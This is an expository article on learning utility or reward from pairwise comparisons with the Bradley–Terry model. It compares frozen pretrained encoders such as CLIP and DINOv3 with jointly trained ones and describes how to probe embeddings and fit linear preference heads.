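# Frozen pretrained embeddings versus jointly trained embeddings for learning utility from comparisons

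## Utility, comparisons, encoders and preference heads

Learning utility from comparisons means fitting a model that gives every output a number, using only data on which of two outputs people preferred. For example, a person might look at three hundred pairs of posters and pick the better one in each. The model then has to score posters that this person has never seen, for instance to sort a thousand new designs. The outputs could also be photographs, chairs or recordings of a robot arm reaching for a cup. Researchers collect choices because few people can say whether a poster deserves a 6 or a 7. Expressing a preference is often far easier than assigning a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

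The model usually has two parts. An encoder, typically a large neural network, turns the poster into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A much smaller preference head turns that vector into the score. Anyone can download a good encoder that a large laboratory trained on hundreds of millions of images. One can keep that encoder fixed and fit only the head, or use the three hundred choices to adjust the encoder too.

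### The Bradley–Terry model

One judgement of which of two outputs a person prefers is a comparison. The number the model assigns to an output x is its utility, u(x), and outputs that people prefer should get higher utilities. People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the model predicts a probability and not a winner. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

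The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If posters a and b have equal utility, the person picks each half the time. If a's utility exceeds b's by 1, the person picks a with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The formula is much older than its use in machine learning. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and it has been widely used in sports ranking and psychometrics. One way to derive it is to assume that a person perceives each poster's utility with some random error and picks the one whose utility seems higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly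 the Bradley–Terry formula.

Fitting the model means choosing u so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison one takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real choice:

loss = −log σ(u(winner) − u(loser))

The sum over all comparisons is the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the model's utility for a is 1 higher than for b. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks a and 1.31 if they pick b. A model that gives every poster the same utility has a loss of 0.69 on every comparison, so a fitted model that can't get below 0.69 on new comparisons has learned nothing useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Utility is usually called "reward" when the score is then used to train an agent.

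The loss depends only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every poster's utility changes no prediction, and a utility of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to another poster's. The unit is also a convention. Some versions of the model multiply utility by a coefficient β for how reliably the person chooses, and doubling every utility while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing β at 1 sets the unit, so a utility gap of 1 always means a 73% probability of choosing the poster with the higher utility.

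When the comparisons fall into separate groups, the data don't show how utilities in one group compare with those in another. For example, if every comparison is between two concert posters or between two film posters, the model will still score both kinds, but nothing in the data supports subtracting a film poster's score from a concert poster's. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point about poems and computer code. For these reasons, one judges a model by its accuracy and calibration on held-out comparisons and by how well it serves its purpose, not by its raw scores.

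The formula also makes the strong assumption that utility gaps add up. If people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between a and c is 2 and the model predicts that people prefer a to c 88% of the time. Real choices need not follow this rule. They can even be circular, as in rock–paper–scissors, and then no set of utilities reproduces them. Fang and colleagues quantify the lost flexibility. A full table of preference probabilities for n outputs has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while the Bradley–Terry model has n − 1 free parameters, so for 100 posters it represents 4,950 probabilities with 99 numbers.

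Training produces utilities even when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives the utilities whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the distance between distributions), with more frequent pairs counting for more. If three posters form a circle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, and all pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, even though people had clear preferences.

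Disagreement between people is a more common problem. Most projects pool the choices of several people and fit one utility for the group. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a text-summary project in which researchers agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, and an instruction-following project in which labellers agreed in 72.6%. This much disagreement puts a noise ceiling on the accuracy one can expect from any model.

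### Encoder and head

In its classical form the Bradley–Terry model gives each item its own free number. That works for tennis players, who keep playing matches. It does not work for a new poster, which has no comparisons behind it, so the utility has to be a function of the poster itself:

u(x) = g(φ(x))

Here φ is the encoder, the vector φ(x) is the embedding of x, and g is the preference head. The simplest head is linear, which means it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, u(x) = w·φ(x). The utility gap between posters a and b is then w·(φ(a) − φ(b)), so fitting the head is ordinary logistic regression on differences between embeddings.

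For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for contrast and one for clutter, with weights 2 and −1. Poster a has the embedding (0.8, 0.3) and poster b has (0.5, 0.7). The utility gap is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 1, so the model predicts that 73% of choices go to a. Real embeddings are much longer, and their coordinates seldom have such clear meanings. Two widely used versions of the image encoder CLIP produce 512 and 768 numbers, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025), and a linear head needs one weight for each number.

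The head can also be a small neural network a few layers deep, which can represent a preference for contrast that holds only when clutter is low. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) used both linear and neural heads to learn which robot behaviours people preferred. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) added up the embeddings of each moment in a trajectory and applied the linear head to the sum.

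### How pretrained encoders get their embeddings

Self-supervised training makes its targets from unlabelled data. DINO, the method of *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), cuts several large and small crops from one image. A student network processes all the crops, and a teacher network of the same design processes only the large ones. Training adjusts the student to bring its output for one crop closer to the teacher's output for another crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. This training moves the embedding of a dog's ear towards the embedding of the whole dog. A network that gave every image the same vector would meet the target perfectly, so methods of this family also need a way to keep the embeddings apart. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) added a second loss on small patches of the image and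 trained on a collection that includes 1,689 million images from the web. Their largest encoder has 6.7 billion weights and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and they designed it to perform well while frozen.

A CLIP-style encoder learns from captioned images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that the original CLIP was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Training embeds the images and captions in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts an image encoder and a text encoder together so that the N true pairings become more similar and the N² − N false ones less similar. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions. Scoring posters requires only the image encoder. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) treats every combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question, and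 adds self-supervised losses in the last fifth of training. Its image encoders range from 86 million to about a billion weights.

An autoencoder learns by compressing an output x and rebuilding it. The encoder φ maps x to an embedding, usually much shorter than x, and a decoder network d maps the embedding back. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, ‖x − d(φ(x))‖², summed over the data. If both networks are linear, the result is closely related to principal component analysis, which summarises data along its directions of greatest variation. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty that keeps the embeddings near a simple reference distribution. The reconstruction loss counts every pixel, so it also rewards embeddings that keep noise and irrelevant detail, an objection that *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) raises.

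A small experiment shows how pretraining can help when labels are few. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, generated points on two intersecting discs in three dimensions, labelled 15 of them by disc, and tried to predict the disc of new points. A classifier trained on only the 15 labelled points reached about 70% accuracy. They then learned a two-number embedding from up to 1,000 unlabelled points and fitted a linear classifier to the same 15 labels. With a method that matches altered copies of a point, much as DINO matches crops, accuracy rose with the number of unlabelled points. With a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, the extra points did not make the embedding more informative. The gain was most striking when the altered copy was a rotation of the point within its own disc, which gives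 the training some information about the labels. Unlabelled data can therefore replace labels, but how well depends on whether the pretraining treats points as equivalent when they are equivalent for the task. The labels here were classes, not comparisons, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons.

None of these recipes uses people's preferences, and each discards some information. The embedding therefore may or may not retain a preference-relevant feature, meaning a property that changes which output people prefer.

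### The options and the trade-off between them

Given a pretrained encoder and a set of comparisons, there are four main courses:

1. Frozen encoder with a trained head. The weights of φ stay fixed and the comparisons determine only g. One can compute each embedding once and store it.
2. Jointly trained encoder. The Bradley–Terry loss changes the weights of φ and g together, starting from pretrained weights or from random ones.
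3. Joint training with reconstruction. The model gains a decoder, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the reconstruction loss, where λ sets how much reconstruction counts.
4. Partial training. Only a few of the encoder's layers change, or the encoder keeps its weights and gains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable correction to them.

Joint training normally uses a Siamese network, which applies the same weights to both posters in a comparison. The name comes from *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (Bromley, Guyon and colleagues, 1993), which ran two identical sub-networks on two signatures and measured the distance between the resulting feature vectors. For preferences, the network computes a utility for each poster, the loss depends on the difference between the two utilities, and the gradients from both posters update the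 shared weights.

A fixed embedding leaves far fewer weights to estimate. A linear head on the largest DINOv3 encoder has 4,096 weights, and training the encoder as well adds 6.7 billion. Three hundred choices carry at most 300 bits, which is little even for a head with 512 weights. A network with billions of trainable weights can overfit by using incidental details of those posters to reproduce all 300 choices, and then predict poorly on new posters. The number of weights somewhat overstates this risk, because an encoder that starts from pretrained weights and is updated in small steps stays close to them. Penalties on large weights and additional training tasks also reduce overfitting.

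With a frozen embedding, the head can use only the information the embedding contains. Suppose a person cares about letter spacing, but the encoder gives the same vector to two posters, a and b, that differ only in spacing. Then φ(a) = φ(b), so u(a) = u(b), and every head gives each poster a 50% chance of being chosen, however many comparisons are collected. An encoder trained on the comparisons can in principle learn to represent spacing, if enough of the choices depend on it.

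Joint training on a small set can lose relevant features too. Brown and colleagues wanted to infer the aim of Atari games from 12 ranked recordings of play, which yield 66 pairs. They warned that an encoder trained on so few preferences alone might overfit and miss features that the true reward depends on. So they trained the encoder on the preference loss together with several self-supervised losses, including a variational autoencoder's, then froze it and fit a linear head to its 64-dimensional embedding.

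## Checking whether a frozen embedding contains what people prefer

No head can separate two posters that the encoder maps to the same vector. Exact ties between different images are rare, and the more common problem is that their vectors are almost the same.

With a linear head, the utility gap cannot exceed the length of the weight vector times the distance between the embeddings:

|u(a) − u(b)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖

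Suppose every embedding has length 1, and posters a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical directions. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.999), or 0.045. If 90% of people prefer a, the utility gap must be 2.2, so w needs a length of at least 49. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, a length of 2.5 is enough. The same limit applies to a neural head, with the steepest slope of g in place of ‖w‖.

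A head with 512 weights and 300 comparisons needs a penalty on large weights, which most restricts the use of features that barely move the embedding, such as letter spacing in posters. Suppose we add (μ/2)‖w‖² to the Bradley–Terry loss, and a difference in spacing moves the embedding by δ. Each comparison then adds at most δ²/4 to the curvature of the loss in that direction, while the penalty adds μ only once. The data outweigh the penalty only after roughly 4μ/δ² comparisons, so a movement ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Lowering μ makes spacing easier to learn, but because posters also differ in other ways, it lets the other 511 weights fit chance patterns.

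### Absent, hard to read or linearly readable

A feature is linearly readable if there is a direction v for which v·φ(x) rises as the feature increases. A linear head can use such a feature directly, but an embedding can also contain features in a form that a linear head can't use. For example, suppose an embedding has one number for the brightness of a poster's text and one for the brightness of its background, each 0 or 1, and people prefer posters where the two differ because those are legible. Any linear head gives the two legible posters, (0, 1) and (1, 0), the same total utility as the two illegible ones, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it can't rank both legible posters above both illegible ones. A small neural head can, because it can compute the absolute difference in brightness.

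A feature is absent from an embedding only if no head can recover it, so one head's failure is not enough to show that it is absent. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested models on pairs of photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or the right of another. They counted a pair as correct only if the model matched both photographs to their captions, so guessing would score 25%. CLIP, which compares image and caption by cosine similarity, scored 1.9%. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes its visual input from the same frozen image encoder, scored 93.2%, so the encoder's output does contain the left-right information.

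CLIP and LLaVA score differently because they use different outputs of the encoder. The encoder divides the image into 576 patches and produces a vector for each one, plus a single vector for the whole image. CLIP uses only the whole-image vector, and LLaVA uses the patch vectors. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on the whole-image vector alone, its accuracy was 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a comparable version that used patch vectors. Most people who store "the CLIP embedding" of a poster store the whole-image vector, so they lose information that the encoder computed. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's training data with the image encoder frozen left its score at 1.9%, and unfreezing the encoder of a similar model, SigLIP, didn't raise that model's score either.

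Whether a feature can be recovered also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, which trains an encoder to match altered copies of the same image and computes the loss on the output of a small extra network called a projection head. In one experiment, the alterations included rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A classifier could identify the rotation 67.6% of the time from the vector before the projection head and 25.6% of the time from the vector after it, where chance is 25%. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) found that earlier layers of CLIP mainly encode colours and simple patterns, while middle layers encode objects and later layers encode whole scenes. If the final vector lacks a feature, an earlier layer or the patch vectors are worth trying before training the encoder.

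### What each kind of pretraining discards

Training an encoder to match altered copies of an image encourages it to ignore the alteration. The usual alterations are random crops, horizontal flips, blurring, conversion to greyscale and colour jitter (random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue). If the encoder gives the red and blue versions of a poster the same embedding, that embedding can't be used to tell them apart. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling red cars from yellow ones. Similarly, training with flips can remove the difference between a layout and its mirror image, and training with crops can remove information about an object's position.

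Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured this loss in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*. They pretrained the same small network several times, each with stronger colour jitter, and estimated how much information each embedding contained about the image's colour histogram. Stronger jitter left less colour information and lowered accuracy on recognising flowers and food, where colour helps. They then added a second pretraining task, predicting how the crop and colour settings differed between two copies of an image. This raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen embedding from 59.2% to 72.2% for flowers. Ordinary supervised pretraining has the same weakness, since it gives every recoloured copy of an image the same label.

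Researchers accept the loss of colour information because training with colour jitter improves object recognition. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without jitter a network can match them by their colour histograms and learn little about objects. In the SimCLR experiments, raising the jitter from one-eighth strength to full strength increased accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, from 59.6% to 63.2%. A high ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder suits a preference that depends on colour.

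CLIP-style training has a different gap. Its loss falls when the embedding separates an image from the wrong captions in the batch, so details that web captions rarely mention, such as letter spacing, have little effect on the loss. *FineViT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing detail to coarse, noisy web captions and to pretraining at low resolution.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for the resulting failures systematically by searching large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. People can easily see the differences within these "CLIP-blind pairs", and they correctly answered 95.7% of simple questions about them, such as which way a dog is facing. The differences fell into nine groups, including orientation, counting, viewpoint, text and colour. The study then tested ten CLIP-style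 models on 15 pairs from each group, again requiring both images of a pair to match their captions. The original CLIP got 19.3% of pairs right, and the best model got 39.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped only with "color and appearance" and "state and condition". No model exceeded 26.7% on orientation, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

The researchers chose these pairs because CLIP confuses them, so the scores don't show how often such confusions occur among ordinary posters. The test also compares the embedding with a caption, a method that gave misleading results in the left–right experiment. A cosine similarity of 0.95 still leaves a distance of 0.32 between vectors of length 1, compared with 0.89 at a similarity of 0.6. By the estimate above, a linear head would need about eight times as many comparisons to learn the smaller difference, provided the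 feature always moves the embedding in the same direction. The differences within "CLIP-blind" pairs are therefore often learnable, but they take more comparisons to learn. Training can also widen the gaps. *un$^2$CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder for visual detail raised its average score on these pairs.

Confusions of this kind still appear in recent tests. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) held colour fixed and counted how often a search for one shape returned another. Errors were concentrated among a few similar shapes, especially pentagons and hexagons. Such confusions are worth checking for when learning preferences over logos.

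Autoencoders neglect small objects because the reconstruction loss counts all pixels equally. If a ball fills 4 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 × 84 game screen, leaving it out affects less than 0.1% of them. The loss also differs from human judgement on patterns. *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss* (2020) describes two reconstructions of a striped image, one with the right stripes shifted by a single pixel and one that is plain grey. The grey one has the lower pixel loss. If black is 0, white is 1 and the stripes are one pixel wide, the shifted version is wrong by 1 at every pixel, while grey is wrong by 0.5, or 0.25 after squaring.

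Losing a small object can ruin performance on a task. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested an agent that averaged a score of 14 in the video game Pong. When they fed it frames rebuilt by a variational autoencoder, which tends to blur out details such as the ball, the score fell to −8. The score returned to 14 when they weighted the pixel error towards the regions that affected the agent's choices and penalised frames that changed the agent's outputs. *Drama* (2024) reports the same kind of failure in Breakout, where a small model's reconstructions often left out the ball and a larger model's usually kept it.

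The average reconstruction error may not reveal that an embedding is missing something people care about. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018), which infers the aim of a game from recorded play, compared two autoencoders on Pong. Their mean squared errors were similar, but one drew the moving ball sharply and the other almost lost it in one frame. A ball missing from the reconstruction is a good reason to test the embedding, though the decoder may be at fault. The problem extends beyond small objects. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found that the directions that explain most of the variation in pixels, which a model trained on reconstruction learns first, can be less useful for recognising objects than the directions that explain little.

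### How recent encoders compare

Chowdhury, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested frozen encoders on 14 visual abilities in *AVA-Bench*, using 218,000 image-question pairs. They attached a small language model to each encoder through a connecting network. For each ability, they trained a separate copy of the language model and network. Each question isolates one ability. To test colour, for instance, they marked a region with little colour variation and asked for its colour, so the model did not also have to find the object.

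SigLIP 2, its predecessor SigLIP, and AIMv2 (an encoder trained to predict images and text together) had the best average ranks. DINOv2 equalled or beat the encoders trained with language on orientation, locating objects and estimating distance, but was much worse at reading text. SAM, an encoder trained to outline objects, was generally weak but excelled at colour. All the encoders did well on texture, recognising objects and judging which of two objects is nearer. They also located large objects about equally well, but differed more as the objects got smaller. The choice of encoder therefore matters a lot for preferences that depend on lettering or the direction a figure faces, but hardly at all for those that depend on texture.

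A good rank in this test doesn't guarantee that the single stored vector contains the feature. A poor rank may occur because the language model fails to use what the encoder provides. When Chowdhury and colleagues fitted a linear classifier directly to DINOv2's features, it identified fine-grained categories, such as bird species, with 66.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 25.7% after the features had passed through the connecting network.

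### How well embeddings rank images

Utility requires an ordering, whereas classification tests measure how well an embedding separates categories. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2025) used seven encoders and nine datasets to test whether a single direction in an embedding can order images by age, crowd size, head angle, aesthetic rating or the decade of the photograph. Four of the encoders were trained on images alone: ResNet-50, ViT-B/32, ConvNeXtV2-L and DINOv2. The other three were CLIP-style encoders with similar architectures.

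They fitted four models for every encoder and dataset: a linear regression on the frozen embedding, a two-layer neural network on the frozen embedding, the encoder fine-tuned along with the head, and a linear regression on the output of the same architecture with random weights. The last model shows how well one can do without pretraining. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and true order on held-out images, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The table gives averages over the seven encoders. Where datasets share an attribute, their names distinguish them.

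| Attribute and dataset | Images for training and validation | Untrained encoder | Frozen, linear | Frozen, nonlinear | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, UTKFace | 13,146 | 0.199 | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| Age, Adience | about 14,000 | 0.266 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Crowd size, UCF-QNRF | 1,201 | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Crowd size, ShanghaiTech-A | 300 | 0.120 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.689 |
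| Crowd size, ShanghaiTech-B | 400 | 0.135 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.840 |
| Head pitch (nodding) | 10,493 | 0.405 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Head yaw (turning) | 10,493 | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
| Head roll (tilting sideways) | 10,493 | 0.151 | 0.218 | 0.326 | 0.859 |
| Aesthetics, AVA | 230,686 | 0.156 | 0.653 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Aesthetics, KonIQ-10k | 8,058 | 0.435 | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
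| Decade of photograph | 1,060 | 0.324 | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.722 |

AVA, a set of photographs with averaged ratings from 1 to 10, is the closest of these to a preference task. It is unrelated to AVA-Bench. The linear fit scored 0.653 and fine-tuning 0.693, and a two-layer head on the frozen embedding closed almost all of that gap. Even with 230,686 images, training the encoder brought no average gain over a slightly deeper head. Fine-tuning helped much more on KonIQ-10k, raising the score from 0.793 to 0.901. KonIQ-10k's ratings depend on distortions such as blur, which pretraining may well discard because they usually don't change what the photograph shows.

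Head roll is the clearest failure of frozen embeddings. The CLIP-style encoders scored between 0.02 and 0.09 on it with a linear fit. A ConvNeXt, the best of them on most other attributes, improved only from 0.06 to 0.09 with the nonlinear head, but reached 0.96 when fine-tuned. The angle is visible in the images and this architecture can learn it, but almost none of it can be recovered from the frozen embedding. Pretraining can even make roll harder to recover, as with ConvNeXtV2-L, which scored 0.298 after pretraining and 0.550 with random weights.

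DINOv2's frozen embedding contains information about head pitch, but a linear head recovers it poorly. On the frozen encoder, a linear head scored 0.716 and a two-layer head scored 0.986, while the fine-tuned encoder scored 0.979. A better head was therefore enough without training the encoder, though the linear score alone might have suggested that the encoder needed training.

The crowd dataset ShanghaiTech-A has only 300 images. On it, fine-tuning scored 0.689 on average and the linear fit scored 0.734. Fine-tuning hurt four encoders, lowering ResNet-50 from 0.799 to 0.529, and helped the other three, raising the CLIP-style ConvNeXt from 0.780 to 0.910, well above the best linear fit on this dataset. Fine-tuning can therefore work with 300 labelled images, but it is much riskier with so few, and the result depends a good deal on the starting encoder. Sonthalia and colleagues tried only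 a limited grid of fine-tuning settings and say that they may have missed better ones. The frozen fits took one or two minutes each, and the fine-tuning runs took between 1 and 24 hours.

The direction can also be estimated from very few examples. Sorting faces in the Adience data along the vector from the embedding of one of the youngest faces to that of one of the oldest gave an average rank correlation of about 0.75. Regression on a similarly small number of age-labelled faces scored close to 0. Examples from the extremes remained at least as good as ordinary labelled examples up to about 1,000 images. Text prompts worked less well than labelled images. With the CLIP-style encoders, the difference between two prompts describing the ends of the scale reached 0.410 on AVA, compared with 0.720 for linear regression, so a failed prompt is weak evidence that the embedding lacks a feature.

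All these models fit numerical labels rather than comparisons. An age or an average rating places an image on a scale, while a comparison only indicates which of two images ranks higher, and a single person's choice is noisier than an average over many raters. Labels for 300 images imply an order for 44,850 pairs, whereas 300 comparisons give only 300 noisy answers. The study is therefore good evidence about what embeddings contain but weak evidence about how many comparisons it takes to extract that information.

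### Finding out which features matter

Before testing an encoder, one needs a list of features that might affect people's choices. The simplest source is to ask people why they chose as they did. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract such a list from the comparisons themselves. Their data are pairs of chatbot answers, and the steps are:

1. Embed both answers with a frozen text encoder, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each vector from a few active features. Theirs had 32 features per dataset, with about 4 active for each pair.
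2. Give a language model five pairs on which a feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe the difference. Then check the description on 300 other pairs and keep it only if it predicts the feature's activity.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the features, with the difference in length as a control.

The first two steps need no preference labels, so they can be done cheaply before paying for any. They show which features vary within the pairs, which the paper calls measurable preferences. If the two posters in every comparison have the same letter spacing, neither a frozen nor a jointly trained encoder can learn the value of spacing from the data. The third step finds the expressed preferences, meaning the features that predict choices. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, answers with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points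 more often, and answers that refused the request won 31 points less often.

The features predicted choices fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.672 over seven datasets. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The features kept 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing, which implies an AUC of about 0.70 for the embeddings. A language model fine-tuned on the comparisons reached 0.766. In a dataset where people had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

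The same procedure could run on image embeddings, and *VisualScratchpad* already applies sparse autoencoders to CLIP. However, a sparse autoencoder trained on frozen embeddings can find only features that the embeddings contain. If the encoder ignores letter spacing, the autoencoder won't find it, however strongly spacing affects people's choices. People's own explanations of their choices can reveal such missing features. The regression also finds only correlations. An answer with headings may win because it is better organised, rather than because of the headings themselves.

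### Testing an encoder for one feature

Suppose people say that they care about letter spacing. One can test a frozen encoder for it in an afternoon, without collecting any preferences:

1. Take about 200 posters of the kind the model will score, and render each one twice, with tight and with loose spacing and everything else unchanged. Also make control copies with changes nobody cares about, such as a one-pixel shift or a different JPEG setting.
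2. Shrink some pairs to the encoder's input size, often 224 × 224 pixels, and look at them. If the difference has disappeared, no training of the encoder at that size will bring it back.
3. Compare the distance between the tight and loose embeddings with the distance between a poster and its control copy. If spacing moves the embedding no more than the control change does, the signal is weak.
4. Fit a linear probe, which is a logistic regression that predicts which poster in a pair has the looser spacing from the difference between their embeddings. Keep both versions of a poster on the same side of the split between training and test data.
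5. Fit a nonlinear probe on the same split: a two-layer network that scores each poster separately, with the prediction depending on the difference between the scores.
6. Repeat both probes with the same architecture and random weights.

The probes have the same form as preference heads, so their results apply directly to those heads. If the linear probe does well, a linear head can use spacing. If only the nonlinear probe does well, the head needs another layer. If neither probe does better than it does on the untrained encoder, pretraining has not made spacing more available. The next things to try are the patch vectors, an earlier layer and another encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder to predict spacing then shows whether the architecture can learn the feature, as it did for head roll.

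The comparison with an untrained encoder is necessary because random networks preserve a good deal of information. On KonIQ-10k, untrained encoders averaged 0.435, so a score of 0.45 there would not show that pretraining helped. With 100 held-out pairs, guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 5 points, so 58% is only weak evidence of better-than-chance prediction.

Pairs that differ only in spacing are an easy test because nothing else changes the embedding. Posters in real comparisons also differ in colour, subject and layout, so it is worth testing the same probes on pairs that combine the tight version of one poster with the loose version of another. Refitting the probes on 25, 50 and 100 pairs helps show how many labels they need. If a probe needs 100 clean labels to detect spacing, a preference head will probably need many more comparisons, because people's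 choices are noisy and depend on more than spacing.

A probe can score poorly because it was fitted badly, even when the encoder captures the feature. For ViT-B/32 on head pitch, Sonthalia and colleagues' nonlinear probe scored 0.505 and their linear probe 0.673, although a two-layer network can represent nearly any linear function. When a nonlinear probe scores low, researchers should try other learning rates and penalties before concluding that the feature is absent.

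Asking people whether they prefer the tight or loose version of each edited poster also tests whether spacing itself affects their choices. A regression on existing comparisons cannot establish this. If people split evenly and show no consistent individual taste, it doesn't matter that the encoder ignores spacing.

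## Fitting a preference head on a frozen embedding

Fitting a linear head takes seconds on a laptop once the embeddings exist. The main danger is overfitting. An embedding often has more dimensions than there are comparisons, and a linear head can then reproduce any set of choices, including random ones.

### The procedure

Suppose we have 1,000 posters, 500 comparisons between them, and an encoder whose embeddings have 768 numbers.

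1. Run each poster through the encoder once and store the vector. At four bytes per number, all 1,000 embeddings take about 3 MB.
2. Normalise the vectors. Either scale each one to length 1, or divide each coordinate by its standard deviation across the posters.
3. For each comparison, call one poster a and the other b at random, and compute the difference z = φ(a) − φ(b). Set y = 1 if the person picked a and y = 0 if they picked b.
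4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts y from z, with no intercept and with a penalty on large weights.
5. Score any poster, old or new, as u(x) = w·φ(x).

Step 4 minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. Logistic regression without an intercept gives option a the probability σ(w·z), so its loss is −log σ(w·z) when the person picks a and −log σ(−w·z) when they pick b. Since w·z = u(a) − u(b), both losses equal −log σ(u(winner) − u(loser)). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this equivalence to work by Springall in 1973.

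The model must omit the intercept because its prediction should not depend on which poster we call a. With an intercept c, the probability of a is σ(w·z + c). After swapping the posters, the probability of b is σ(−w·z + c), and the two add up to 1 only if c = 0. If people tend to pick the poster on the left, one can let a be the left poster, fit an intercept to account for that tendency, and drop it when scoring.

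Normalisation matters because the penalty applies equally to the weight on every coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation enlarges those that barely vary, which helps if one of them tracks a relevant feature such as letter spacing, but hurts if they are mostly noise. Scaling embeddings to length 1 suits CLIP-style encoders, because their training compares only the directions of embeddings. Subtracting the average embedding has no effect, because it cancels in z, the difference between the two embeddings.

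Storing the embeddings makes refitting much faster. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) timed training on 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. A three-layer network on stored embeddings took 28 seconds on a CPU, while a low-rank adapter in a language model with 2 billion weights took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. One can therefore try dozens of penalties and random subsets of the data in the time it takes to train the adapter once. Fitting a linear head is also a convex problem, so it has no false minima and the result doesn't depend on a random starting point.

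### How a linear head fits random choices

The 500 difference vectors z are usually linearly independent when every comparison uses two posters that appear in no other comparison. Suppose they are, and that we replace people's answers with coin flips, written as s = +1 for a and −1 for b. The head reproduces every flip if its weights w satisfy w·z = s in every comparison. This gives 500 linear equations in 768 unknowns, which have a solution because the vectors are independent. The head can therefore fit all 500 coin flips, but it still predicts new ones with only 50% accuracy.

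Multiplying these weights by 10 changes every utility gap from 1 to 10 and lowers the loss per comparison from 0.31 to 0.00005. Multiplying them again lowers it further, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow for as long as training continues. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that, when the vectors are linearly independent, the length of w grows to infinity under gradient descent, while its direction converges to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. With real choices the direction may still be useful, but the predicted probabilities for new pairs all approach 0 or 1, including for the many pairs where the prediction is wrong.

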